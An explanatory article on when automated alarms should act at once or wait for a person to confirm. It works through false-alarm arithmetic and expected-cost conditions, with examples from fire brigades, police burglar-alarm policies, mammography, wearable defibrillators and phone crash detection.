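# When automated alarms should wait for human confirmation

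## Alarms, false alarms and the choice to wait

An alarm is a system's signal that a dangerous event may be happening or about to happen. Smoke detectors, missile-warning satellites, heart monitors, school security cameras and software that scans chatbot conversations all raise alarms. A false alarm is one with no real event behind it. A missed event is a real event that gets no response, either because no alarm sounded or because a person dismissed the alarm. Whoever installs a detector has to decide in advance whether the system will act on an alarm at once or wait until a person, the reviewer, confirms that the danger is real. A system that acts at once will also act on false alarms. Waiting for confirmation may delay the response too long in a real emergency, and the reviewer may get it wrong.

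Between acting on an alarm and doing nothing, a system can notify someone, escalate or wait. A bank's fraud alert can involve all three. When the American bank Extraco suspects a card payment, it notifies the customer by text and asks whether the payment is genuine. If the customer doesn't reply within five minutes, the bank escalates by sending an email, and five minutes after that it telephones. (Elsewhere, escalating might mean asking a more senior person.) The bank waits between messages. After 20 minutes without contact, it acts by disabling the card, according to Extraco Banks' *How will I be contacted with a Fraud Alert?* Until then, the messages have only disturbed the customer. Once the card is disabled, a customer whose payment was genuine may be left at a till with no other way to pay.

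The distinction between telling and acting is less clear when a message goes to the public. A missile warning sent to every phone in a region is only text, but people will leave their cars and run for shelter because of it, so a rule should count sending it as an action.

### What the threshold does

Most detectors measure something that tends to accompany danger, such as smoke density or heart rate, and raise an alarm when the reading crosses a set value, called the detection threshold. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a simplified glaucoma test based only on fluid pressure in the eye. In its hypothetical population, readings below 10 always mean a healthy eye and readings above 40 always mean a diseased one, but the two groups overlap in between. A threshold of 20 catches 90% of the people with glaucoma but also flags half of the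 healthy people. A threshold of 35 flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with the disease. A threshold of 10 catches virtually every case but also flags a great many healthy people.

No setting eliminates both false alarms and missed cases, because sick and healthy people can have the same reading. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, distinguishes a system's threshold from its ability to tell events from non-events. That ability usually depends on the system's technology, and users can do little about it. The threshold is a setting, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

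Sometimes the trade-off is between error and time. An earlier collision warning gives the driver longer to brake. But Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that more of those early warnings will prove unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or the hazard cleared by itself.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a setting that suits one use can be badly wrong for another. Swets and colleagues criticize HIV testing as it stood in 2000 for this problem. The antibody tests had thresholds meant for screening donations, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and nobody changed them when clinics began using the same tests to tell people whether they had the virus.

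### Why most alarms about rare events are false

If only the harm from each kind of error mattered, alarms should often be set to be very sensitive. A missed crack in an aircraft wing can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm only grounds the plane for inspection. But Swets and colleagues observe that such cracks are so rare that a very sensitive setting produces an unworkable number of false alarms. This follows from the arithmetic of rare events, so it affects good detectors as well as poor ones.

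Take a detector that catches 99% of real events and fires falsely in only 1 of every 1,000 checks where nothing is wrong. Suppose a real event occurs in 1 of 100,000 checks. Over ten million checks the results come out roughly like this:

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

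Of 10,099 alarms, 99 are true. The share of true alarms, which statisticians call the positive predictive value and which the letter *p* stands for here, is just under 1%. In general, if *b* is the base rate (how often real events occur among all checks), *h* the fraction of real events that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of harmless checks on which it fires anyway, then

$$p = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

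The formula shows that, in the example, reducing false alarms would raise *p* far more than catching more events. A detector that caught every event would raise *p* only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 checks, would raise it to about 9%.

For an alarm to be right at least half the time, the detector's likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − *b*)/*b*. This ratio, *h* divided by *f*, is how many times likelier the detector is to flag a real case than a harmless one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the requirement for tools that courts use to predict violent offences by defendants awaiting trial. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99. At 1 in 100,000 it must be at least 99,999, and the detector in the example, which sounds excellent, has a ratio of only 990. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores without changing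 their order leaves the ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. A vendor who recalibrates the same scores will therefore do little to fix the false alarms unless the threshold also moves, in which case the detector will catch fewer real events.

So *p* depends on how common real faults are as well as on the detector. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes laboratory experiments on a simulated chemical plant, where the alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. Changing only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to about 82%, raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. A figure for *p* measured in one hospital or city may therefore be useless in another.

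People find it hard to judge how likely an alarm is to be real, even when their job depends on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that number often give 80% instead, which is the share of cancers the test detects.

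Real systems behave as the arithmetic predicts. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, Welsh police ran face-recognition software over a crowd of about 170,000. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports 2,470 flags, of which 2,297 were false. That is only between one and two false flags per hundred fans, but 93% of the flags were wrong. The share of false alarms is even higher for automatic fire alarms. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* reports that less than 1% of calls from non-residential systems turn out to be fires.

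Such alarms are still useful. In the worked example, the alarm raised the chance of a real event a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That is high enough to justify investigating but usually too low to justify evacuating a hospital, which is the case for having a person check first.

### What a human check gains and loses

Fire services have tried waiting for human confirmation on a large scale. Since October 2024 the London brigade has not sent crews to automatic alarms between 7am and 8.30pm unless somebody confirms a fire, though it exempts many kinds of building. Scotland's service made a similar change for offices, shops and factories, where automatic alarms had been sending crews to about 28,000 false alarms a year. Call handlers there now ask questions before sending crews. Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *Fire crews see reduction of 52 false alarm call outs every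 day* reports a drop that would amount to around 19,000 call-outs over a full year, or two-thirds of the old total.

Human review also filters alarms in German breast screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software showed radiologists a warning on 2,233 examinations. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, of which 541 led to a recall for further tests and 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. If every warning had triggered a recall automatically, about four times as many women would have been recalled after a warning. The counts don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were for women who had cancer.

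A reviewer needs information beyond the alarm itself to filter out false alarms. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had such information in 1983, when he disbelieved a report of five incoming American missiles because he thought five far too few for a real attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts this case but warns against extrapolating from it alone. The chemical-plant experiments provide better evidence. Participants with nothing to check an alarm against could do no better overall than obey every alarm or ignore every alarm, whichever was right more often. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. When Manzey and colleagues gave another group access to the underlying readings, that behaviour almost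 vanished, and people checked nearly every alarm, even when 90% were false.

Checking took about eight seconds per alarm and left participants less time for other work. When at least half of the alarms were false, participants who could check completed about 61 orders in a parallel task, compared with about 75 for those who couldn't. In a real emergency, people in danger have to wait while someone checks. The Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *FAQs reducing unwanted fire alarm signals* confirms that the response will wait until a keyholder can reach the building and investigate.

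A reviewer can also dismiss a real problem. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examines cancers found between screening rounds in a Swiss programme. Radiologists had noticed and discussed an abnormality at the earlier screening in 26.1% of these cases, but they investigated further in only 13.5% of all the cases (and found no cancer then). In roughly one case in eight, therefore, they discussed an abnormality and decided not to investigate it. Radiologists had raised these flags themselves, without software, and what they noticed may not always have been the later tumour. Still, the figures suggest that requiring human confirmation can add a risk of missing real cancers.

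Suppose the worked example also had a reviewer who, to use invented figures, correctly dismissed 95% of false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of true ones. False actions would fall from 10,000 to 500. Missed events would rise from 1 in 100 to about 6 in 100, and the response to the other 94 would be delayed. That trade-off looks very good for blocking a bank card, but it may be terrible for a fire in a building full of sleeping people.

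Where to set the threshold also depends on the reviewer's habits. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds*, argue that tuning a detector as though it decided alone can make the final human decision worse. Their example is a smoke alarm so sensitive that the occupants learn to ignore it. This is an instance of alarm fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many false or unimportant alarms. Although such an alarm misses almost no fires, the occupants may be less safe than with a less sensitive one.

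London's confirmation rule depends on what is at stake. Crews respond to alarms in homes, hospitals, hotels, prisons and schools at any hour without confirmation. For other buildings, smoke, a smell of burning or water flowing through a sprinkler system counts as confirmation. Under London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024), the control room treats a building as residential and sends a crew if it isn't obvious whether people sleep there and the caller can't say. The rule prevents fewer callouts than its main requirement suggests. The brigade still attended 47,500 automatic alarms in 2025, compared with about 52,000 false ones counted in the year to March 2024 (London Fire Brigade, 2024). The two counts don't cover quite the same thing, but night-time calls and exempt buildings evidently account for many of the callouts.

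These rules put action and confirmation in one of three orders. Under *confirm first*, the system sends nothing and does nothing until a reviewer approves, as with an alarm in a London office at noon. Under *act unless cancelled*, the system acts at the end of a countdown unless a person stops it. Extraco, for example, disables a card after 20 minutes without a reply. Under *act, then check*, the system acts at once and a reviewer confirms or cancels afterwards. Nationwide, a British building society, blocks the card, texts the customer about the suspicious payment, and unblocks the card within minutes if the customer replies that the payment was genuine.

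## Working out whether a human check is worth the delay

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives one method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, which is to compare the expected cost of their decisions. The comparison requires the probability that each candidate misses a real failure and the probability that each raises a false alarm. It also requires how often failures happen and what right and wrong decisions are worth, neither of which depends on who does the job. Each candidate's expected cost is the sum of every outcome's cost multiplied by its probability, and the candidate with the lower total gets the job.

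Suppose 1 check in 100 involves a real failure (all figures here are invented). A machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless checks, while a person misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the machine is better, because its average harm per check equals about 0.06 false alarms, against 0.11 for the person. If a miss does only ten times as much harm, the person is better with the same error rates, at about 0.02 against 0.05.

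Sheridan and Parasuraman compare a person and a machine as alternatives for the same job. Under *confirm first*, they work in sequence, and the person reviews only what the machine has flagged. The reviewer can remove false alarms but can't catch events that the machine missed, and the check takes time. So the calculation has to begin when the alarm sounds and include the harm that waiting could cause.

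### The cost of each choice

Let *p* be the share of alarms that are true, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, *L* the loss if a real event gets no response, and *D*(*t*) the extra loss from responding *t* minutes late. The reviewer approves a true alarm with probability *s* and a false one with probability *f*. Each review costs *r*. All losses and costs are measured relative to an immediate response to a real event, which counts as zero.

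An alarm can then turn out in four ways:

| Alarm and reviewer's decision | Probability | Cost of acting at once | Cost of confirming first, before *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, approved | *ps* | 0 | *D*(*t*) |
| True, dismissed | *p*(1 − *s*) | 0 | *L* |
| False, approved | (1 − *p*)*f* | *F* | *F* |
| False, dismissed | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) | *F* | 0 |

Acting at once makes no use of the reviewer, so its expected cost per alarm is just (1 − *p*)*F*. Confirming first costs

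$$p\,[\,sD(t) + (1-s)L\,] + (1-p)fF + r$$

A false alarm that the reviewer approves costs *F* under both rules, so that term cancels when one expression is subtracted from the other. Confirming first is cheaper when

$$(1-p)(1-f)F > p\,[\,sD(t) + (1-s)L\,] + r$$

The left side is the saving from false alarms that the reviewer stops. The right side adds up the harm from responding late to real events, the harm from wrongly dismissing real events, and the reviewer's time.

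*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler condition of the same kind for software that reads figures from financial documents. If the software is right about an entry with probability *q*, review is worthwhile only when *q* is below 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*, where *e* is the chance that an error remains after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. If 1 − *e* − *c*/*L* is zero or negative, review is never worthwhile, however doubtful the entry. Because the condition has no term for delay, it is suitable for invoices but not for fire alarms.

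The value of review also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon and passes risky predictions to an expert. When a missed warm day cost five times as much as a review, passing risky predictions to a simulated expert who made no mistakes cost slightly more overall than full automation. When a missed day cost 100 times as much as a review, it cost 78% less. A high cost for misses favoured review because the expert also saw days that the software had wrongly predicted to be safe. A reviewer who sees only alarms cannot catch those misses, so a larger *L* always counts against waiting for that reviewer.

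### A worked example

In a system with *p* = 0.1, *F* = 1, *L* = 100, *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01, one alarm in ten is true, and a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false action. Acting at once causes an average harm of 0.9 per alarm. The reviewer stops nine in ten of the false alarms, which prevents 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of that harm.

If the reviewer approves 95% of true alarms (*s* = 0.95), confirming first pays when

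$$0.81 > 0.1\,[\,0.95\,D(t) + 0.05 \times 100\,] + 0.01 = 0.51 + 0.095\,D(t)$$

so *D*(*t*) must be below about 3.2. If the harm grows steadily from nothing to the full 100 over an hour, it passes 3.2 in just under two minutes.

The 5% of true alarms that the reviewer dismisses take away 0.5 of the 0.81 saving, more than half, before any delay is counted. With *D*(*t*) set to zero, the condition becomes 0.81 > 10(1 − *s*) + 0.01, which requires *s* to be above 0.92. A reviewer who dismisses more than 8% of true alarms therefore makes things worse on average, even if the answer comes instantly. With a perfect reviewer, the check is still worthwhile only while *D*(*t*) is below 8.

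The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of alarms that are true. If only 1% were true, the same 95% reviewer would be worth waiting for until the delay cost reached about 87, nearly the whole loss. If more than about 15% were true, that reviewer would never be worth waiting for. A better detector can therefore make a worthwhile wait harmful, so an organisation that upgrades its sensors should redo the calculation.

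When true alarms are very rare, another option is to ignore every alarm, which has an expected loss of *pL* per alarm. At *p* = 0.001, that loss is 0.1, compared with about 0.115 for confirming first, even without delay, and about 1 for acting at once. Reviewing such a detector's alarms isn't worthwhile until the detector is improved.

### Requiring two approvers

A natural response to a fallible reviewer is to add a second and require both to approve. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses this arrangement for organisations that choose between good and bad projects. If the two reviewers judge independently, the chance that both approve a project is the square of the chance that one does, so fewer bad projects and fewer good projects get through.

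In the worked example, requiring two approvers lowers *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 and *s* from 0.95 to 0.9025, and doubles *r* to 0.02. Even with no delay at all, the expected cost of confirming first is

$$0.1 \times 0.0975 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1 + 0.02 = 1.004$$

Requiring two approvals is worse than acting at once, which has a loss of 0.9, and much worse than using a single reviewer, which has a loss of 0.6 if the delay is negligible. The second approver reduces the loss from false actions by 0.081 but increases the loss from missed events by 0.475. Sending the second approver only the alarms that the first has approved would save some review time, but the total loss would still be about 0.996. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that more levels of approval take more time, so *D*(*t*) would grow.

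The result reverses if either reviewer's approval is enough. The pair then approves 99.75% of true alarms and 19% of false ones, and with no delay the loss falls to about 0.22. Sah and Stiglitz compare the two arrangements by looking at the cases where the reviewers disagree. Out of 1,000 alarms here, the reviewers would disagree on about 162 false ones and 9 or 10 true ones. Acting on all of these would add losses of 162 from false alarms but prevent losses of about 950 from missed events, so a disagreement should count as approval. If a missed event did little harm and a false action did a great deal, it should count as rejection.

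All of this assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models checking facts, mathematics and code. The average correlation in underlying errors between openly available models from different families was about 0.6, where zero means independence. For repeated answers from one model, the median correlation was 1. If two reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second changes no decision, and the cost in the worked example is 0.61 whether one approval or two are required. Li and Hai studied models, not people, but two guards looking at the same blurred camera image could easily make the same mistake.

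### Estimating the quantities

The obvious estimate of *p* is the share of past alarms that reviewers approved, but their mistakes distort it. If *A* is the share they approved, then *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and so

$$p = \frac{A - f}{s - f}$$

In the worked example, the reviewer approves 18.5% of alarms, although only 10% are true. *From Alarms to Probabilities* corrects for reviewer error in a study of vibration alarms on industrial machinery. People reviewed samples from different groups of alarms on a running system, and the study then adjusted the fault rates for the reviewers' measured errors.

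Changing the detection threshold also changes *p*. Gadala and colleagues argue that the best threshold depends on whether a person checks the alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* supports this point, using a model in which the machine and the person are two detectors that see partly overlapping information. A fair comparison therefore uses the best threshold for each rule. Otherwise a manager may reject human review because it was evaluated at a threshold that doesn't suit it.

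The reviewer's *s* and *f* have to come from cases where somebody knows the right answer. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating accuracy from audited decisions. The audit must include dismissed alarms, because otherwise a wrongly dismissed event looks the same as a correctly dismissed false alarm. It also needs many real events. The worked example depends on whether the reviewer approves 95% or 92% of them, and estimating that rate even to within three percentage points takes about 200 real events. A bank sees that many frauds quickly, but a missile-warning centre will never see that many attacks and has to rely on drills, in which people may behave differently.

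There are usually plenty of past false actions to use in estimating *F*, and the main danger is leaving out some of their effects. For an evacuation, *F* should include the harm done if people ignore the next one, as well as the lost working hours. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, put the cost of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor at more than $250 million, not counting the shortening of the reactor's life. *L* should include only the harm that a response could have prevented. If a building would collapse whatever anyone did, its value doesn't belong in *L*.

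Review uses the reviewer's paid time and also makes other cases wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the extra waiting that each minute of review adds for everything else in the queue. This extra waiting grows steeply as reviewers approach capacity. In the standard model of a single reviewer with randomly timed arrivals, if checks average one minute, the average wait before a check starts is one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time and nine minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If the waiting cases are other alarms, the wait belongs in *t* for those alarms, and including it in *r* as well would count it twice.

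An estimate of the delay may be little better than a guess. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone system that listens for signs of distress and asks friends to verify an alarm before it goes to the police. The study estimated how long friends would take from how quickly people responded to new posts on three Facebook pages and in two Facebook groups. Those response times are weak evidence of how quickly a particular friend would answer an urgent request, and the real delay could be shorter or longer. The system also produced a false alarm every two and a half to three hours for volunteers with longer recordings, even after it merged alarms that came close together. Friends who get several false alarms a day will probably respond more slowly.

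An average response time can hide the long delays that cause damage. A reviewer might answer within a minute nine times in ten and take 21 minutes otherwise, for an average of about three minutes. If damage starts only after five minutes, that average looks harmless, but in one real event out of ten the response comes 16 minutes after the damage has begun. The right figure is the average of *D*(*t*) over the actual response times, including cases where nobody answers.

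Leaving out *D*(*t*) can determine the result. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated an oilfield where an odd sensor reading could mean wear, weather or a cyberattack. Waiting six hours before deciding had the lowest cost in 113 of 144 combinations of assumptions, which were mostly about costs. But the model assigned no cost to the wait itself. By the study's calculation, deciding when the alarm sounds becomes preferable if each hour of an attack does more than roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the harm of missing it entirely. An intruder could plausibly do that much harm in an hour.

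Whether a human check is worth the delay can change within seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, considers an engine-failure alert during an aircraft's takeoff run. Below a speed called V1, the crew should stop, and from V1 onwards they should take off and then make an emergency landing. The alert may be false, and the pilot has only a second or two to recognise it, understand the situation, decide and start braking. By comparing expected losses, Inagaki proved that the pilot should decide while the aircraft is well below V1, but the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between these cases, who should decide depends on the situation.

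Inagaki's analysis also allows for a pilot who always has the final say, provided that the cockpit display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". The pilot then doesn't have to work out what the failure implies at that speed. In later experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, though, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. For alarms like this one, the condition needs working out separately for different amounts of remaining time, each with its own values for *s*, *f* and *D*(*t*).

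### When the loss is catastrophic or unknown

Dividing the whole condition by *F* leaves only ratios, so the decision requires a judgment of how many times worse a missed event is than a false action, not a dollar value for *L*. It is often easier to find the ratio at which the decision changes and judge whether the true ratio is above or below it. In the worked example, if the delay does harm equal to 1% of *L*, confirming first is better as long as *L* is less than about 134 times *F*. People who can't agree whether a missed event is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a false action can still agree to act at once, because both ratios are well above 134.

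Emergency planners similarly calculate how high the risk from a volcano must be to justify evacuation. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, weighs the high expense of a mass evacuation against the possibly much greater harm to people if it is called late or not at all. For the volcanic field under Auckland in New Zealand, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates the chance of death above which evacuating an area is worth the expense. With a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, that threshold is about 0.8% for a three-month evacuation and 0.3% for one month. Valuing a life at NZ$1.8 million raises the figures to about 2% and 0.7%. The range is more than sevenfold, so the method doesn't settle every case. But a 5% risk is above all four thresholds, so evacuation would be worth the expense at either value of a life.

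When *L* is very large, it is usually worth acting on alarms that are probably false. Minson and colleagues modelled an ideal earthquake warning system for users with different ratios of preventable damage to the cost of acting. A user with a ratio of 100 who acted only when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely avoided 28% of the losses. Lowering that threshold to 5% avoided 80% of the losses, even though 79% of the alerts were false. Most people are in roughly this position because getting under a desk takes almost no effort, but a reactor operator is not. Nobody can confirm these alerts first, because the shaking arrives before a scientist or emergency manager could approve them.

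The reasoning fails if *L* is infinite. The expected loss from confirming first is then infinite unless the reviewer is perfect, so the condition favors acting on every alarm, including one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis covers criteria other than expected value, but the best-known alternative, choosing the rule with the least bad worst case, doesn't solve this problem. It also means acting at once whenever *L* exceeds *F*, regardless of *p*.

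The calculation usually remains useful because a false action can be catastrophic too. The same radar reading may lead to a mistaken order to take shelter or a mistaken order to launch nuclear missiles, but *F* is far larger for the launch. *L* also differs, because sheltering protects people from incoming missiles, while retaliating doesn't stop missiles already in flight. Each action therefore needs its own calculation, and one alarm may justify sounding a siren at once while the launch waits for as much confirmation as possible.

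### Who bears each error

The most serious objection to expected cost is that it adds together harms to different people. In 1,000 alarms from the worked example, acting at once produces 900 false actions and no missed events. Confirming first with a single reviewer, and with negligible delay, produces 90 false actions and five missed events, which reduces the total cost from 900 to 600. But if the operator bears the cost of false actions and reviews while members of the public bear the cost of missed events, the operator's costs fall from 900 to 100 and the public's rise from zero to 500.

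An operator who sets *L* alone has a reason to set it low. When a false action would hurt an outsider, the operator has a similar reason to set *F* low. If a school's camera mistakes a harmless object for a gun and armed police confront a pupil, the pupil bears most of *F*, while the school is likely to worry about *L*.

Defenders of the method can fairly reply that any rule trades these harms against each other, and that writing down *L* and *F* at least lets other people challenge them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* asks organisations to estimate such quantities or set them through a documented policy process. The operator can also publish the expected number of each error for each group before combining them into a total, or give more weight to harm that falls on people who had no say. Compensation works only for some errors. A bank can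 refund a customer whose card it blocked by mistake, but nobody can compensate someone who died because a reviewer dismissed the alarm.

For harms like that, a fixed limit may be better than a price. The operator then picks the cheapest arrangement that stays within the limit. London's fire brigade does something close to this when it sends crews to homes and hospitals without waiting for confirmation, regardless of the average saving from waiting.

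Suppose reviewers in the worked example may dismiss no more than 2% of real events. A single reviewer exceeds that limit, even though using one has a lower expected cost than acting at once. If either of two independent reviewers can approve an action, they dismiss only 0.25% of real events, but false actions rise from 90 to 171 per 1,000 alarms. If the pupils or customers who suffer false actions also set a limit, say 100 per 1,000 alarms, neither arrangement is acceptable, and the operator needs a better detector or better reviewers. Comparing only total expected cost would hide the conflict between these limits.

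Setting a limit still means trading one harm for another. Letting either of two reviewers confirm an alarm, instead of relying on one, prevents between four and five missed events per 1,000 alarms but causes 81 more false actions, or about 17 for each additional event caught. Whoever sets the 2% limit has accepted that trade and should be able to defend it to the people who will face the false actions.

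## Choosing the order of action and confirmation

The comparison so far omits two of the three orders, *act unless cancelled* and *act, then check*. The best order depends mainly on how fast harm builds up in a real event and how much of the action a person can still undo after a false alarm.

### Burglar alarms: evidence before police

Seattle's police adopted a confirm-first rule for burglar alarms in October 2024 (Bosch, 2024). When a door or motion sensor trips, the signal goes to a private monitoring company, which must find evidence of a crime in progress, such as video, audio or a witness who sees someone breaking in, before police will respond. The city's 911 centre received about 13,000 burglar-alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report (Seattle Police Department, *Monitored Alarms*). Police still respond to panic, robbery and duress alarms, which a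 person sets off deliberately.

Pittsburgh's figures are even lower. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports that nearly 9,100 burglar-alarm calls in 2023 led to 39 police reports, only six of which involved a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby.

The condition from the previous section shows why such low shares favour waiting. This example assumes that the monitoring company stops nine in ten false alarms, and it leaves out the cost of the company's time. At *p* = 4%, confirming first is better as long as late responses and wrongful dismissals together do less harm per real break-in than about 22 wasted police visits. If only six in 9,100 alarms are real, the limit is about 1,360 wasted visits. Both shares are approximate, because police records can miss a burglary that nobody reports.

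Confirmation works poorly when a real burglary leaves the company nothing to see or hear. If a shop has only motion sensors, police won't respond unless a witness comes forward, so the reviewer's chance of approving a true alarm, *s*, could be far below 95% for that shop.

Under Seattle's earlier, weaker check, the monitoring company made two phone calls to try to reach someone responsible for the property before asking for police. False dispatches fell by 26%, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Seattle ECV Policy Cuts False Alarm Dispatches by 26%*. The city also suspended police response at 414 locations that had produced nearly a quarter of the previous year's false dispatches. The alarm industry prefers this approach because it penalises the worst systems without delaying the response to others. The trade magazine SDM points out that, in four large areas, an average of 87% of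 alarm users had no police dispatch request in a year, and that San Jose dropped its evidence rule after businesses and homeowners objected. But in 2023, after years of fees and phone checks in Seattle, more than 96% of the city's alarm calls still led to no arrest or report.

### Fire alarms: a limited time to investigate

Under NFPA 72, the American fire-alarm code, bells and strobe lights normally start within ten seconds of a detector's signal. The code also allows a positive alarm sequence, which gives staff time to cancel the general alarm before it sounds. *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* (Rietz, 2017) explains the sequence using the code's 2016 edition. When a detector goes off, someone at the control panel has 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal. Trained staff then have 180 seconds to find the source and reset the panel. The general alarm sounds if nobody acknowledges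 the signal, staff don't reset the panel in time, or a second detector goes off.

Staff can therefore delay the general alarm for at most 195 seconds. The separate 15-second limit is useful because it quickly shows when nobody is at the panel. With a single 195-second limit, the alarm would take more than three minutes to sound in that case.

Having staff confirm a fire before the alarm sounds suits places where a false evacuation is unusually harmful, such as an operating room, or where false alarms are predictable, such as a theatre that uses stage smoke. A theatre can use this sequence during performances, when trained staff are present, and return to an immediate alarm when the building is empty. The local authority must approve the arrangement, and NFPA Journal (2022) adds that the building needs a detailed response plan.

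Staff have only three minutes to work out which detector has gone off and why, and to judge whether there is a fire, so they need to know the building. Rietz notes that the code demands "trained personnel" without defining the term. Rietz also warns owners to repair unreliable detectors rather than use the delay to compensate for them. This is sound advice, since a repair reduces false alarms without making anyone wait in a real fire.

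### Wearable defibrillators: the patient as reviewer

A wearable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat of someone at temporary risk of cardiac arrest. If it detects a dangerous rhythm that persists, it warns the patient and then delivers a shock. A conscious patient can hold off the shock by pressing two buttons at once. An unconscious patient can't, so the device delivers the shock if it gets no response.

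*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reviews how this works in practice. In a European registry of 781 patients, ten received a total of 13 appropriate shocks, while 22 held off a total of 47 shocks. Recordings showed that 24 of the 47 alarms were for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers that can be fatal. The rest were for rhythms from the upper chambers. So in about half of these cases, the device had correctly identified a dangerous rhythm, but the patient was still well enough to press the buttons. The patient's response gave information that the rhythm alone didn't about whether a shock was needed at that moment.

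The registry can't show what would have happened to those patients without the buttons, or whether any of them should have let the shock go ahead. In a German study of 19,598 patients, only 105 (0.5%) received inappropriate shocks, but the study had no comparison group without buttons. De Sensi and colleagues also doubt that the evidence supports giving the device to as many people as doctors now do. Their doubt is about whether shocks prolong lives, which is separate from whether the buttons prevent unwanted shocks.

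### Phone crash detection and the calls it makes

Recent iPhones and Apple Watches use the same logic after a suspected car crash. The device sounds an alarm and shows an alert for ten seconds, during which the user can call for help or dismiss the alert. If the user does neither, Apple says the device starts a 30-second countdown with loud whoops and strong vibrations. It then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its location. A user who is unhurt but didn't cancel in time is supposed to stay on the line and explain.

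Calling for help unless the user cancels works badly when uninjured people don't notice the alert. MacRumors (2022) reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic crash notifications from skiers' phones and watches in one weekend in December 2022, even though Apple had updated the detector the month before to improve it. Early in 2023, the same centre took 185 automatic crash calls in about a week. Its director warned that staff could become desensitised to them, according to MacRumors (2023). Apple sent four representatives to watch the dispatchers work for a day, and said the feature had already helped to save several lives.

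Each such call can take up responders as well as a dispatcher. Livermore Fire District says its crews and others have often had to search for the source of a call and found an unharmed person who didn't know their device had made it. According to Highways News' *VESOS highlights emergency false alarm identification solutions*, energetic dancing at a music festival in Leicestershire caused smartwatches to make more than 700 emergency calls, though that account comes from a company that sells a way to identify false calls.

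*Automation With Intelligence* (Chiaramonte, 2026) reports that one US county received more than 200 crash notifications in under a year and verified only 10 as emergencies. This is weak evidence of a typical rate because Chiaramonte doesn't name the county and sits on the board of a group that promotes alarm verification.

Better figures exist for eCall, the emergency-call system in newer British and European cars. The airbags often trigger it, and occupants can also press a button. RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that about a third of automatic calls and about three-quarters of manual calls in the UK in 2024 were false alarms. People pressed the button by mistake or misunderstood it, and car dealers pressed it during demonstrations. Having a person start the call therefore didn't make it more reliable than the automatic trigger. Local rates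 vary. In Augsburg, Germany, more than 75% of the roughly 350 eCalls received in a year were false, according to Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes*.

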